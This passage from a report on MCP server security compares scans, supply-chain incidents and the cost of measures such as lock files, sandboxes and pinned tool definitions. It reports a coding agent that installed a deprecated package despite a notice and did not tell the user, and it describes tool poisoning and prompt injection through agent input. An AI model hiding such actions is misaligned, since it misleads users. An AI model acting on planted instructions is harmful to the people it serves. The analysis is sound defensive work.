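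The descriptions in the census are the summaries shown in the registry, not the tool definitions that the model reads. Ameur and colleagues examined those definitions more closely in a smaller sample of 604 releases and found 1,197 changes to the input formats of existing tools. In 580 cases every old call still worked, so a developer testing for compatibility would have noticed nothing. Yet at least 76 of the 580 added or widened an input that determines what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. At least 66 of these came from no more than six servers, so the 76 are evidence that such changes happen but a poor guide to how often they happen elsewhere.

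Ameur and colleagues also surveyed eight clients and scanners to see whether any would ask the user to approve a tool again after its input format had widened. They ran four and relied on documentation or code for the others. They found none that asked for approval again, though they could not settle the question for two. The code editor VS Code, for example, keeps an approval as long as the tool's identifier stays the same. Vercel's software kit for building AI applications can report any change to a tool, but the developer has to switch that check on. Eight products are a small sample, but a missing check in one popular editor leaves far more people unprotected than a missing login on one obscure server.

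### Credentials and permissions

For *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) had a language model read the instruction files of 5,205 open-source servers and classify the credentials that each server uses to reach the services behind it. About 53 per cent of the servers used fixed API keys or access tokens, and 8.5 per cent used OAuth. The model could not identify the type for another 26.4 per cent. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells credential management, and his sample favoured repositories with many stars.

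The 53 per cent figure measures how many servers lack short-lived credentials. It is a poor guide to how many lack narrow ones, because a fixed key can have narrow permissions and instruction files seldom show how much access a user gave it. Kapner and colleagues found some evidence of broad permissions on the user's side. In 67 setups, 2.5 per cent of the total, the settings approved very wide classes of command in advance, such as any Python program. They did not test whether other rules on the machine still restricted what those agents could do.

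### Malicious servers and popular ones

The census found no tool poisoning in 14,353 servers, although the problem has received a great deal of attention. This result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 0.027 per cent, or about four servers. The result applies only to overt wording, such as an instruction to hide an action from the user, because the scanner could not recognise disguised instructions.

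Li and Gao searched a larger, older collection of 67,057 entries, gathered from six registries in June and July 2025. They found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions. Most were demonstrations of the attack, including a server that its author had made vulnerable on purpose for teaching.

Li and Gao mainly studied weak code and weak checks by registries, not missing logins. Their totals for the four registries that link to code hosted elsewhere add up to 833 servers with exploitable code, but some servers appear in several registries, so the number of distinct servers is probably lower. Of the servers they could analyse, the share with exploitable code ranged from 1.2 per cent in MCP Store to 4.4 per cent in mcp.so. They checked 41 of the mcp.so cases by hand and confirmed 37. They also counted 516 listings that led to old GitHub account names an attacker could claim. Among 5,659 setup examples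 on mcp.so, they found nine exposed GitHub tokens, five of which still worked.

The census suggests that GitHub stars, which people give to projects they like or want to follow, are a weak guide to security for users who can't inspect a server's code. Across all the scanned servers, the correlation between stars and the number of findings was 0.008, or practically zero. Serious findings were least common in the most-starred tenth of servers, at 7.5 per cent, and most common in the second-lowest tenth, at 18.6 per cent, with no steady trend in between.

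The odds of a serious finding are about a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none, once the analysis adjusts for the amount of code, the age of the project and a few other traits. But popular servers tend to contain more code, and servers with more code tend to have more findings. Half of the servers in the registry have one star or none, so star counts don't help with many choices. Silent change was a more useful warning sign. Servers with a history of it had about three times the odds of a serious finding, possibly because developers who are careless about announcing changes are also careless about security.

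### Why the figures differ

The table shows how much the result depends on what the researchers examined and counted.

| Source | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | No authentication | 40.55% |
| *Exposed by Design* | 464 live servers in one scan | Tools usable without a credential | 23% |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 live servers, tested in more depth | No OAuth | 91.8% |
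| *Same Name, Different Server* | Code of 14,353 registry servers | Unauthenticated exposure, corrected | 6.83% |
| *Same Name, Different Server* | Code of 14,353 registry servers | Dependency with no version constraint, corrected | 2.75% |
| Kapner and colleagues | 1,063 agent setups with MCP configuration | Server package with no version | 24.5% |
| Skverer | Instruction files of 5,205 servers | Fixed key or token | 53% |

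Much of the gap between 6.83 and 40.55 per cent comes from which servers each count included. The census total includes the many servers in the registry that run on the user's own machine. These never accept network connections, so they can't be open to strangers. Zhou and colleagues counted only servers that were already on the internet. A server's code can also differ from how it is run, because an operator can put a login service in front of a server whose code has no authentication, or switch off authentication that a developer built in.

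Lists of public servers include many that hardly anyone uses. In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 17,630 entries from six marketplaces and kept only 8,401 as valid projects, after discarding entries such as placeholders and abandoned copies. Live servers also come and go quickly. Of the 464 servers in one scan for *Exposed by Design*, 193 had disappeared three days later. A count on a single day therefore gives a short-lived experiment the same weight as a service with thousands of users.

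Different scanners can give opposite results for similar servers. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, ran existing security scanners on 64,611 servers. The scanners rated 96.89 per cent as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Tim Schipper, who runs his own scanner, reports in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (2026) that it puts 63 per cent of servers in its lowest risk band. He adds that most dashboards show the same green mark for a server in which the scanner found nothing and one whose code it never read. His own collection included 1,944 servers that would have received a good grade although no one had analysed their code.

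### Missing by choice, by default or for good reason

These counts don't show why a measure is missing. The developer of an open server may have decided to add a login later, may never have thought about it, or may be offering public weather data that needs no protection. A server may use a fixed key because the service behind it doesn't support OAuth. A missing measure has been put off only if it would have been useful and the person responsible could have used it, and a scan from outside can rarely establish either.

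The counts are also a poor guide to what companies use. Zhou and colleagues could not see servers on private networks, the census covers only the public registry, and Kapner and colleagues searched for repositories that advertise AI agent tools. Company servers might be safer, since many companies already have a login service and staff to run it, or less safe, because a developer who expects the company network to keep strangers out has less reason to add a login. The server with 5,000 customer records was internal and was counted only because it was reachable from the internet.

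## Attacks on agent tools and what would have stopped them

Scans can count missing measures, but they don't show whether attackers exploit the gaps. Four incidents between September 2025 and October 2026 give some evidence. In each, malicious code reached users through a channel developers already relied on to install software. The published accounts don't test all six measures, but they describe the attacks in enough detail to work out what most of the measures would have done.

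### The unofficial Postmark server

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. A developer published an MCP server on npm, `postmark-mcp`, that let agents send email through the service. According to Postmark's *Security Alert*, the company had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own server on npm before the incident. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, reports that the developer copied Postmark's official code from GitHub and published it under the same name.

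The first 15 versions of the Postmark-MCP package worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates that version to 17 September 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reports that Koi published its findings on 25 September. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, so the malicious version was available for about a week. The deletion didn't remove the copies already on users' machines, which kept forwarding mail.

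Koi estimated that the server was copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth were in active use, which gave 300 organisations, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT gives about 1,643 downloads in total, so 1,500 can't have been a steady weekly rate. Some of those downloads were presumably of earlier, harmless versions. Neither Koi nor Postmark names a victim.

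A lock file would have kept users on an earlier version until they accepted the update. They would then have been safe only if a reviewer had noticed the new line or Koi's warning had arrived before they accepted it. An allowlist could have kept the package out, because anyone who checked the publisher would have found that it wasn't Postmark. A reviewer who read only the code of the first 15 versions would have found nothing wrong.

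The other measures would have done little. Koi found no change apart from the added line, so a pin on the tool's definition would still have matched. The server sent the copies through Postmark's own service, which a sandbox would have had to allow. A narrow credential would have protected other parts of the account, but the server needed permission to send mail, which was all the attack required. A login would not have helped, because the attacker had written the server.

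### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs use many companies' language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions that searched a machine for passwords, keys and tokens and sent them to an outside address. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its release process. Some victims had not chosen to install LiteLLM but got it through other programs that depend on it, including MCP servers. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that the attack was discovered when an MCP plugin running in Cursor installed the package as a dependency.

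PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from the upload of the malicious LiteLLM versions to their quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, but the longer time fits the downloads better. PyPI puts normal traffic at about 1,700 installations a minute, which would produce only 68,000 in 40 minutes but about 258,000 in 152 minutes. The 119,000 downloads are 46 per cent of that larger number, and PyPI concludes that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations had no fixed version and took the newest one. Many of the installations were probably by automated systems, so the number of people or companies affected is much lower.

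This incident comes closest to a direct test of pinning. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a package of the program and everything it needs, pins its dependencies to fixed versions. Customers who ran the image were not affected.

Pinning delays a bad release but doesn't reveal it, so someone else has to find the problem in the meantime. PyPI recommends a related precaution, setting the installer to ignore any release less than, say, three days old. That would also have been enough here, but only because a bug in the malware crashed machines. Trend Micro (2026) argues that without the bug, nobody would have noticed and the theft would have continued.

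Narrow credentials limit the damage even if nobody notices the attack. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found that the attackers used stolen credentials within hours, according to the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026). A token that expired after an hour would often have been useless by then, while one that lasted a day might still have worked. A key that could only read one database would have exposed only that database.

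A sandbox would have hidden most of the machine's keys from the malware and could have blocked the outside address. But PyPI reports that the malware ran during installation, and AgentBox, the sandbox Bühler and colleagues tested, applies its network limits only after installation. An allowlist would not have helped much, since LiteLLM was a genuine and popular package that most reviewers would have approved. Logins and pinned tool definitions were irrelevant to the attack.

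### The June 2026 worm

Shai-Hulud is a family of worms, which are malware that spreads by itself. These worms steal the credentials that developers use to publish packages, then use them to release infected versions. In early June 2026, a variant called Hades reached PyPI. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud ‘Hades’ variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that the security firm Socket found 37 malicious files across 19 packages, then another 23 malicious package versions a day later.

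Some of these were real packages the attackers had taken over. On 8 June, they used stolen tokens to publish malicious versions of six bioinformatics packages in under a minute, according to Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026). Others were new packages with names meant to attract agent developers, such as `openai-mcp` and `langchain-core-mcp`. Corgea (2026), another security firm, considers the new packages more dangerous than the scientific ones because developers who install MCP tools often keep GitHub tokens and cloud keys on the same machine.

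Endor Labs says it quarantined the six hijacked packages within 30 minutes. It is unclear how long the MCP-themed packages stayed up or how many people installed them. Socket counted 473 infected files across npm and PyPI in the wider campaign after 1 June, but that number only covers what the attackers published.

A lock file would have blocked the hijacked versions of real packages, but it would not have protected someone installing `openai-mcp` for the first time. An allowlist would have blocked that unknown package but let through a new release of an approved one, so an organisation would have needed both.

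The lock file also has to cover the server's dependencies. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that in a test by the network security company Corelight, an MCP server fixed at one release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version because the program that started the server ignored the project's lock file. A hijacked dependency could have entered during any of those changes. Corelight then installed five servers from lock files and started them 457 times over two weeks, and their packages never changed.

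Short-lived publishing credentials might have slowed the June attack, which relied on stolen tokens. PyPI encourages developers to replace permanent tokens with temporary ones that a trusted build system obtains for each release. But attackers can steal temporary tokens too. In an earlier wave in May, the attackers got into the build systems of TanStack, a maker of web development tools, and the AI company Mistral, and stole temporary tokens before they expired, according to Xakep's *Код червя Shai-Hulud опубликовали на GitHub* (2026). The infected releases carried valid and accurate attestations, which are signed records of who built a piece of software and how, because the real build systems had produced the releases.

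Narrow credentials and a sandbox would have limited what the worm could steal from people who installed an infected package. The worm also couldn't have spread further from a machine with no publishing token. Measures against open servers and changed tool definitions would have made no difference, because it didn't depend on either.

### The Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, an attacker placed altered copies of the editor extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the storage that Cursor's marketplace uses to deliver extensions. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received them, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*. Like an MCP server, an editor extension is outside code that runs with the user's access.

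The code collected details such as the user's name, email address and network address. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that seemed to hold passwords or keys, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). It then tried to set up remote access to the machine. Cursor says this failed on most Mac and Windows machines because a key step required administrator rights that the extension didn't have. Cursor also says that Open VSX, the public catalogue from which it gets its extensions, never carried the altered version, contrary to early reports.

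Users can fix an extension's version and turn off automatic updates, which gives much the same protection as a lock file gives for packages. Anyone who had done this before 29 October would have kept the genuine extension. An allowlist based on names would have let the altered one through, because it appeared under Anthropic's name in Cursor's own marketplace. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Help Net Security that checking the publisher's name doesn't help when the publisher is real.

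Cursor was in a better position than its users to catch the change. After the attack, it confirmed that every other extension in the marketplace was authentic. If it had routinely compared its stored files with the originals on Open VSX, it could have found the altered copies sooner.

Short-lived credentials might have stopped the attacker much earlier. Cursor had issued an access key to Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, and Fireworks exposed it. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions, a few of which contained credentials. The attacker used those to reach some of Cursor's internal tools, and data from Cursor's systems included the credential used to publish the extension. Most of the session records dated from 2025, so short-lived credentials in them would probably have expired before the attacker found them. But only Cursor and the others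 who issued those credentials could have set them to expire, while the 5,000 users could only limit what an attacker would find on their own machines.

A sandbox for MCP servers would not have contained the extension, because the extension runs inside the editor. Containing it would have required sandboxing the whole editor. Pinning tool definitions would have had no effect, because the code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the agent used any tool.

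### The measures compared

The table sets the six measures against the four incidents, from the point of view of someone who used the affected software.

| Measure | Postmark server | LiteLLM | June 2026 worm | Claude Code extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login for network servers | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Lock file or fixed version | Prevented, unless the user accepted the update | Prevented | Prevented for hijacked packages; no effect on new lookalikes | Prevented, if automatic updates were off |
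| Pinned tool definitions | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Little effect | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Allowlist | Prevented, if the reviewer checked the publisher | Little effect | Prevented for lookalikes; no effect on hijacked packages | No effect if it went by name |
| Sandbox | No effect | Limited | Limited | Limited, if it held the whole editor |

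Fixed versions would have helped at least partly in all four incidents, and they are among the quickest of the six measures to set up. Logins and pinned definitions would have helped in none, but this is weak evidence against them because all four attacks used malicious code in downloadable software. Logins matter for other failures, such as the customer database that was open to the internet. Attacks through tool definitions may also be harder to discover. Security firms routinely scan the packages on npm and PyPI, but a remote server can change a tool's description for an afternoon and then change it back, leaving nothing in a public registry to examine.

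### What is known about losses

None of the published accounts of these four incidents gives a figure for the money lost. In a similar attack in 2025, a developer lost a confirmed $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension in Cursor. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* reports that the extension imitated a popular tool for writing cryptocurrency programs and ranked above it in search results.

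Companies have confirmed some thefts of data. In the May wave of Shai-Hulud, the attackers reached the accounts of two OpenAI employees and took some credentials and a limited amount of source code, according to Xakep. OpenAI had to replace the certificates that prove its software is genuine, so older versions of its Mac application were due to stop working. The attackers also offered to sell about 450 of Mistral's code repositories for $25,000. Mistral confirmed that some of its published packages had been compromised but said its main repositories were unaffected.

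Download counts are a poor substitute for loss figures. The Hacker News' *Eclipse Foundation Revokes Leaked Open VSX Tokens Following Wiz Discovery* (2025) reports that, according to the operator of Open VSX, the 35,800 reported downloads of one set of malicious extensions overstated the number of victims because bots and the attackers had inflated the count. A count can also be too low, since it misses people who received the code inside another program. TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* (2026) gives these uncounted infections as the main reason the campaign's full impact is unknown.

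A manager could look at this record and reasonably decide to wait. Confirmed large losses are rare. The malicious releases with known dates were gone within hours or about a week, and the remote access in the Claude Code extension failed on most machines. The census of the official registry found no overt tool poisoning. Even a few hours of work on each server may seem like too much to prevent a loss the company has never seen.

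But the victims of these attacks often had little chance of noticing a loss. The Postmark server still delivered every email, so the sender had no reason to look for a hidden copy. Stolen keys can also cause harm later and at a different company. The exposure at Fireworks contributed to the attack on Cursor's users, and Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) links the same breach to data thefts at Uber and Notion. A company that can't tell how an attacker obtained a key won't record the theft as a loss from an agent tool.

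Few losses have been confirmed, but that is only partly reassuring because victims don't usually notice. The hidden losses aren't necessarily large, and the total can't be determined from the public record. The record is a better guide to who has most to lose. Putting off security measures is easy to defend for a server that reads public weather data and holds no credentials, but much harder for a machine like the one in Corelight's lab. Zorz reports that in a single week that machine's MCP servers connected over 1,600 times to 11 management systems, including the one for the firewall.

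## Why small measures need continuing work

As a precaution, the configuration of the machine in Corelight's lab specified an exact release or code snapshot for every MCP server, yet the software those servers depended on still changed from week to week. A lock file prevents this and takes under an hour to set up. But someone has to keep it current for as long as the server is in use, which may take far longer than the setup did. Other measures also need upkeep, which helps explain why people who know about them still put them off.

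### A fixed release with changing parts

Corelight sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about risks like this one. Zorz reports that the AI assistants on the lab machine started their servers with uvx, a program that downloads and runs a Python package in one step. For one server, uvx used the package's general list of requirements instead of the project developers' lock file, so it chose the versions of about 60 packages again each time it rebuilt the installation.

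Across the 15 resulting sets of dependencies, 23 packages differed. They included the encryption library, a library for a common kind of login token, and MCP's own software development kit. Nothing in the account suggests that any of the changes was malicious.

An assistant started one server 162 times in a week, and uvx mostly reused a stored copy rather than downloading new code. But the store held 19 separate builds of the same release, about one for every two days. At that rate, a malicious version that stayed online for two and a half hours, as LiteLLM's did, would have had roughly a 5 per cent chance of reaching the machine. The risk from any one attack is small, but it applies to every package the server depends on and to every machine set up this way.

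Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from its own lab and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them, the recommended installation method fetched dependencies from a public registry, either at every start or whenever someone installed or rebuilt the server. The 35 were not a random sample, so the result can't be generalized to all MCP servers. James Lagermann, who found the problem, told Zorz that every administrator he had spoken to used at least one server like this. He notified the maintainers or distributors of all 23. One vendor is now repackaging its server, and a company that runs an exchange for AI agents has added the issue to its security reviews.

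Corelight froze the five servers that stayed identical through 457 starts by installing them from lock files, fixing the exact snapshot of each server's code, starting the installed copy directly and turning off update checks. However, when the team froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, and some of the 40 were important for security. A user who installs from someone else's lock file also misses any updates that person has missed.

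A frozen server can need daily attention. The servers Lagermann maintains, for example, are checked for vulnerabilities every night, and any affected server is updated the next morning.

### Pinning only the direct dependencies

Developers can also pin only some of their dependencies. A JavaScript project lists the packages it uses directly, usually with a range of acceptable versions for each. The developer can replace each range with one exact version but has no control over the ranges those packages set for their own dependencies. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) tested how much this partial pinning achieves.

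The study covered 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other JavaScript projects from GitHub, most of them popular and active. For each project, it simulated what npm would have installed on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023, first with the project's own version ranges and then with every direct dependency pinned. This was possible because npm has an undocumented option that ignores anything published after a given date. The simulation assumed that nobody updated the project's version settings during the year.

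| Average per project | Original version ranges | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies open to automatic updates | 432.35 | 427.83 |
| Automatic updates since the first date | 30.30 | 24.86 |
| Dependencies with a known vulnerability | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Packages present in more than one version | 22.38 | 23.51 |

On average, pinning closed only 1 per cent of the routes by which a malicious update could arrive automatically. It raised the number of vulnerable dependencies by 27 per cent and the number of outdated direct ones by 47 per cent. The simulation somewhat overstates these increases, because it pinned each package to the oldest version in its range and never updated it. A developer who pinned the newest version and updated it every month would do better, but the updates would take time.

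The effect also depends on the size of the project. He and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which pinning changes the number of open dependencies, *F*, in a project with *N* packages as follows:

change in ln(*F* + 1) = −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*N*)

The result is −0.19 at 50 packages, or about 17 per cent fewer open dependencies, and +0.06 at 1,000 packages, or about 6 per cent more. He and colleagues put the crossover at 498 packages, and 26 per cent of the GitHub projects were at least that large.

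Pinning can increase exposure because of how npm handles version conflicts. Suppose a project uses a date library and also uses a calendar package that needs version 1.3 or later of the same library. If the project accepts any version from 1.2 up to 2.0, npm can install one recent copy for both. If the project pins version 1.2, npm installs that copy for the project and a newer one for the calendar package. Each copy can bring in further dependencies with open ranges, and in a large project these ranges can outnumber the ones that pinning removed.

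Most other package managers, including Python's, allow only one version of each package, so pinning can't add copies in this way. Pinning would probably still have little benefit there, according to He and colleagues, and version conflicts would take more work to resolve. Many MCP servers probably have far fewer than 498 packages (the one in Corelight's lab had 69). For them, the likelier problem is that partial pinning looks like a complete measure but gives little protection.

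### Freezing the whole set

He and colleagues recommend full lock files to application developers because these also fix the versions of indirect dependencies, which partial pinning leaves open. In their sample, 44 per cent of the GitHub projects already kept a lock file with their code. Their results are consistent with Corelight's frozen servers and with the LiteLLM attack, which did not affect customers whose versions were all fixed.

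An npm lock file fixes dependency versions only for the top-level project. A developer who publishes an MCP server as a package can maintain a lock file carefully, but people who install the package will still get whatever versions npm selects at the time. Each user has to make a separate lock file and then judge each update, work that other users of the same server either duplicate or neglect.

A simulation by He and colleagues tested a way to share this work across a network of almost 1.6 million npm packages. In it, the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their direct dependencies, reviewed every update immediately and caught every malicious one. The average share of npm downloads affected by an attack on a major package fell by 30 per cent. It would fall by 76 per cent if npm changed its rules so that those maintainers could pass their full lock files on to users. These figures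 are optimistic because no real reviewer catches everything, but they suggest that a few well-placed reviewers could spare many users the same work.

A reviewer can accept a fix only if someone has written it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes research by the security vendor Glow Labs on servers that Anthropic had published as examples. The maintainers archived them in May 2025 and no longer release security updates. Glow Labs counted more than 17.3 million npm downloads of such discontinued packages since July 2025 and found four serious vulnerabilities in the archived servers. One lets an attacker who plants instructions in the agent's input run any command on the machine, even though the user approved only web browsing. Glow Labs has seen no attacks that use these flaws.

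If a server is discontinued with a flaw unfixed, keeping the same version with a lock file or updating to the newest one leaves the flaw in place, so the user has to move to a different server. An AI coding agent can undo that move by choosing the old package name, which it learned in training. In one session that Glow Labs examined, the agent looked up the package, received a notice that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user. The research covered only sessions in which an agent had suggested or installed a discontinued server, so it doesn't show how often agents do this.

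### Warnings that someone has to read

Scanners meant to reduce the work of reviewing servers also create work, because their results need checking. Chen and colleagues checked scanner alerts for MCPZoo, their collection of servers, and found that fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results.

Suppose a scanner sends ten alerts a week and each takes 15 minutes to investigate. The reviewer would spend 130 hours a year on them, and at the accuracy Chen and colleagues found, more than half of the alerts would be false. A company may put off buying a scanner because of those hours rather than the price.

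A scanner that raises few alerts can be worse than one that raises many, because it may be missing attacks. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports that the scanner MCP-Scan missed almost all of the 120 malicious servers generated for the study, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. A company therefore can't safely spend much less time reviewing a server just because its scan came back clean.

Pinned tool definitions cause a different kind of interruption. Every alert correctly reports a change in the text, but the change may be harmless. Ameur and colleagues counted 2,004 approval requests over 604 releases, or more than three per release. Someone who has approved dozens of harmless rewordings may approve a poisoned one without reading it.

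Language models are reducing the work involved in some of this reading. In *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*, Desimone (2026) describes a tool he built in one afternoon for the security company Elastic. It compares each new release of the 15,000 most downloaded packages on npm and PyPI with the previous one and asks a model whether the changes are malicious. Three days later, the tool flagged a hijacked release of Axios, one of the most popular packages on npm. This shows that one person with a laptop can now screen updates that would once have needed a team, although one success doesn't show how often the tool misses an attack or raises a false alarm.

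Docker, which makes container software, uses models in a similar way for its catalogue of MCP servers. It fixes each server to an exact snapshot of its code. Whenever a server's developers release an update, two AI coding agents examine the changes and write a report. A person still has to make the final decision because the code could contain text meant to mislead the agents.

### Login rules that keep changing

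A developer who adds a login to an MCP server has to keep up with changes to the protocol. Anthropic notes that the July 2026 revision was the fifth specification release in under two years. Each of the four releases after the first changed the login rules. The table draws on Zhou and colleagues' history of the protocol and on the protocol's changelogs.

| Revision | Main change to the login rules |
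|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required login for remote servers |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 becomes the standard for logins; automatic client registration recommended |
| June 2025 | Servers point clients to a login service, which can be separate; clients must state which server a token is for |
| November 2025 | Client metadata documents become the preferred form of registration; clients can request permissions in stages |
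| July 2026 | Automatic registration deprecated; clients must keep separate credentials for each login service |

Some of these changes closed security holes. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog, the June 2025 rule about tokens prevents a malicious server from obtaining a token meant for another server. A developer who had finished building a login in April 2025 therefore had good reason to revisit it two months later.

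The rules for registering applications changed most often. Companies traditionally arrange registration in advance, but any MCP application may connect to any server. The March 2025 revision therefore recommended dynamic client registration, in which the login service automatically creates a record for each application and returns an ID.

In a post on client registration, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers list the problems this caused for people who run login services. The same application registers again on each new machine, so the database keeps growing and an administrator may see thousands of records for one product. The service has no safe way to tell an application that its ID has expired. Because anyone can add records, the administrator has to limit requests to stop an attacker from flooding the database. Zhou and colleagues also found at least one flaw in the registration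 step of nearly all the logins they tested.

With client metadata documents, the application's ID is a web address where the developer publishes a short file listing the application's name and permitted return addresses. The login service reads this file when a user signs in. One file serves every copy of the application, which eliminates the growing database and the expiry problem. The developer still has to host the file, and the login service has to fetch files from untrusted addresses, so its operator must block requests to the company's internal network and limit fetch time and file size.

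The March 2025 recommendation had become a fallback within eight months, according to the November changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and the maintainers deprecated it after sixteen months. Many servers still offer it. Zhou and colleagues found it on 46 per cent of OAuth servers, a count that includes some duplicates.

Developers don't have to switch immediately. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog also introduces a deprecation policy that gives them at least twelve months before a feature can be removed. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules new revisions for each March and September. Under these two rules, the first regular release that could remove automatic registration is the one planned for September 2027. The schedule makes the work easier to plan, but developers should expect two sets of changes a year.

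Official software kits do part of the conversion. GitHub (2026) had its MCP server ready five days before the July revision came out. The server's login step worked differently under the new rules, and the official kit for the Go programming language included a wrapper that supports both old and new applications. The protocol's maintainers had also published tests that an AI coding agent can use to check its own changes. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, the maintainers write that authorization takes up most of implementers' integration time. GitHub has a paid team for this work, but a volunteer with a few hours a week may reasonably decide to wait until the rules settle.

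### Maintainers working alone

An older security scheme, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), gives some idea of what happens when small projects take on this kind of work. SLSA is a set of graded requirements for building software so that it is harder to tamper with. Its tools produce attestations that others can check before installing a release. In *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework*, Tamanna, Fahl and colleagues (2024) collected 1,523 discussions of SLSA from the issue trackers of 233 GitHub repositories. They used software to sort the discussions by topic and read 179 closely.

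The largest group, 901 discussions, was about complicated implementation, and 355 of these were about maintenance. Updates to the SLSA tools left documentation that no longer matched the code, and small adjustments broke links. Some automated checks failed without any message, so developers couldn't tell whether their tests had passed. One user gave up on the automated process and checked the software's hash by hand. Another 357 discussions were about unclear terms and instructions.

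These numbers measure what people discussed, not how many hours they lost. The sample includes only SLSA's own projects and others that used its tools, so it leaves out developers who looked at the requirements and never started.

Only 19 discussions were about the rule that every change needs a second reviewer, but better tools can't easily solve the problem they describe. Many open-source projects have a single maintainer, who has nobody to ask for a review. Participants suggested that lone maintainers could review one another's projects, which would help but would also give each of them a second project to follow. The 2023 version of SLSA postponed the part of the scheme that contained this rule.

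The same shortage affects MCP servers. Archestra's *Every 10th MCP server is one person*, a vendor's analysis of its catalogue, finds that about a tenth of servers have only one contributor. That person may have to write the tools, answer users, update dependencies and keep up with each revision of the login rules. If they stop, nobody else can release a fix.

Even a company with a paid team leaves a good deal of upkeep to its users. Lawrence (2026), in *Where Apollo MCP Server Stands on the OWASP MCP Top 10*, checks the software company Apollo's own server against ten common risks listed by OWASP, a software security non-profit. The server's design removes one of the ten without further effort, but other protections need upkeep. For example, the server supports separate permissions for each operation, but the team running it has to turn them on and maintain the list by hand. If the team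 lets tools update while the server is running, it also has to keep reviewing their descriptions.

### Which measures stay cheap

Whether a measure takes little work depends on the period considered. The total time is the set-up time plus the yearly upkeep multiplied by the number of years. The table gives the totals over three years. The figures are rough estimates of the time needed by someone who already knows the system, except for the 20 minutes for a sandbox manifest, which Bühler and colleagues measured.

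| Measure | Set-up | Upkeep per year | Total over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow key, replaced every three months | 1 hour | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Pinned definitions, with an existing wrapper | 30 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| Sandbox | 20 minutes, plus 1 day for containers | 1 hour | About 1.5 days |
| Lock file | 1 hour | 6 hours | 19 hours |
| Login, with an existing login service | 1–3 days | 1 day | 4–6 days |
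| Allowlist for a few dozen servers | 1–2 weeks | 6 days | 23–28 working days |

The lock file estimate is based on one half-hour review a month. The estimate for pinned definitions is based on monthly releases, two minutes per change, and the rate of changes that Ameur and colleagues found. The login estimate is based on two revisions a year at half a day each, and the allowlist estimate on two requests a month at two hours each.

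Narrow credentials take the least work overall. Once the user has restricted a key to reading one database, it stays restricted without further attention, and replacing it takes a few minutes. Tokens that expire and renew automatically take even less work than such a key, if the service supports them. A sandbox also takes little work over time for a server whose requirements seldom change, because most of the work is setting up the containers, and later servers can share them.

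Lock files take little time to set up, but upkeep accounts for 18 of the 19 hours. A company with 30 servers would spend 180 hours a year on that upkeep. Pinned definitions would take the same company about 40 hours a year, which is manageable if someone is assigned the work but easy to neglect otherwise. An automated first review like Desimone's could reduce both figures. Allowlists also need continuing work, on a larger scale, because requests for new servers keep arriving after the first inventory.

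Adding a login takes some work even at first, and the amount of upkeep depends on who uses the server. An operator who controls both the server and the applications that connect to it can stay on one version of the protocol for a while, but the developer of a public server has to support applications that update at different times.

People can avoid the upkeep by freezing a server's version and never reviewing it again. That still blocks malicious updates, but known vulnerabilities accumulate, and updating the server gets harder the longer it is put off. A small team with an hour to spare but no time for monthly reviews may get more lasting protection from restricting the server's key than from a lock file that nobody will maintain.

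## Who pays for a measure and who bears the loss

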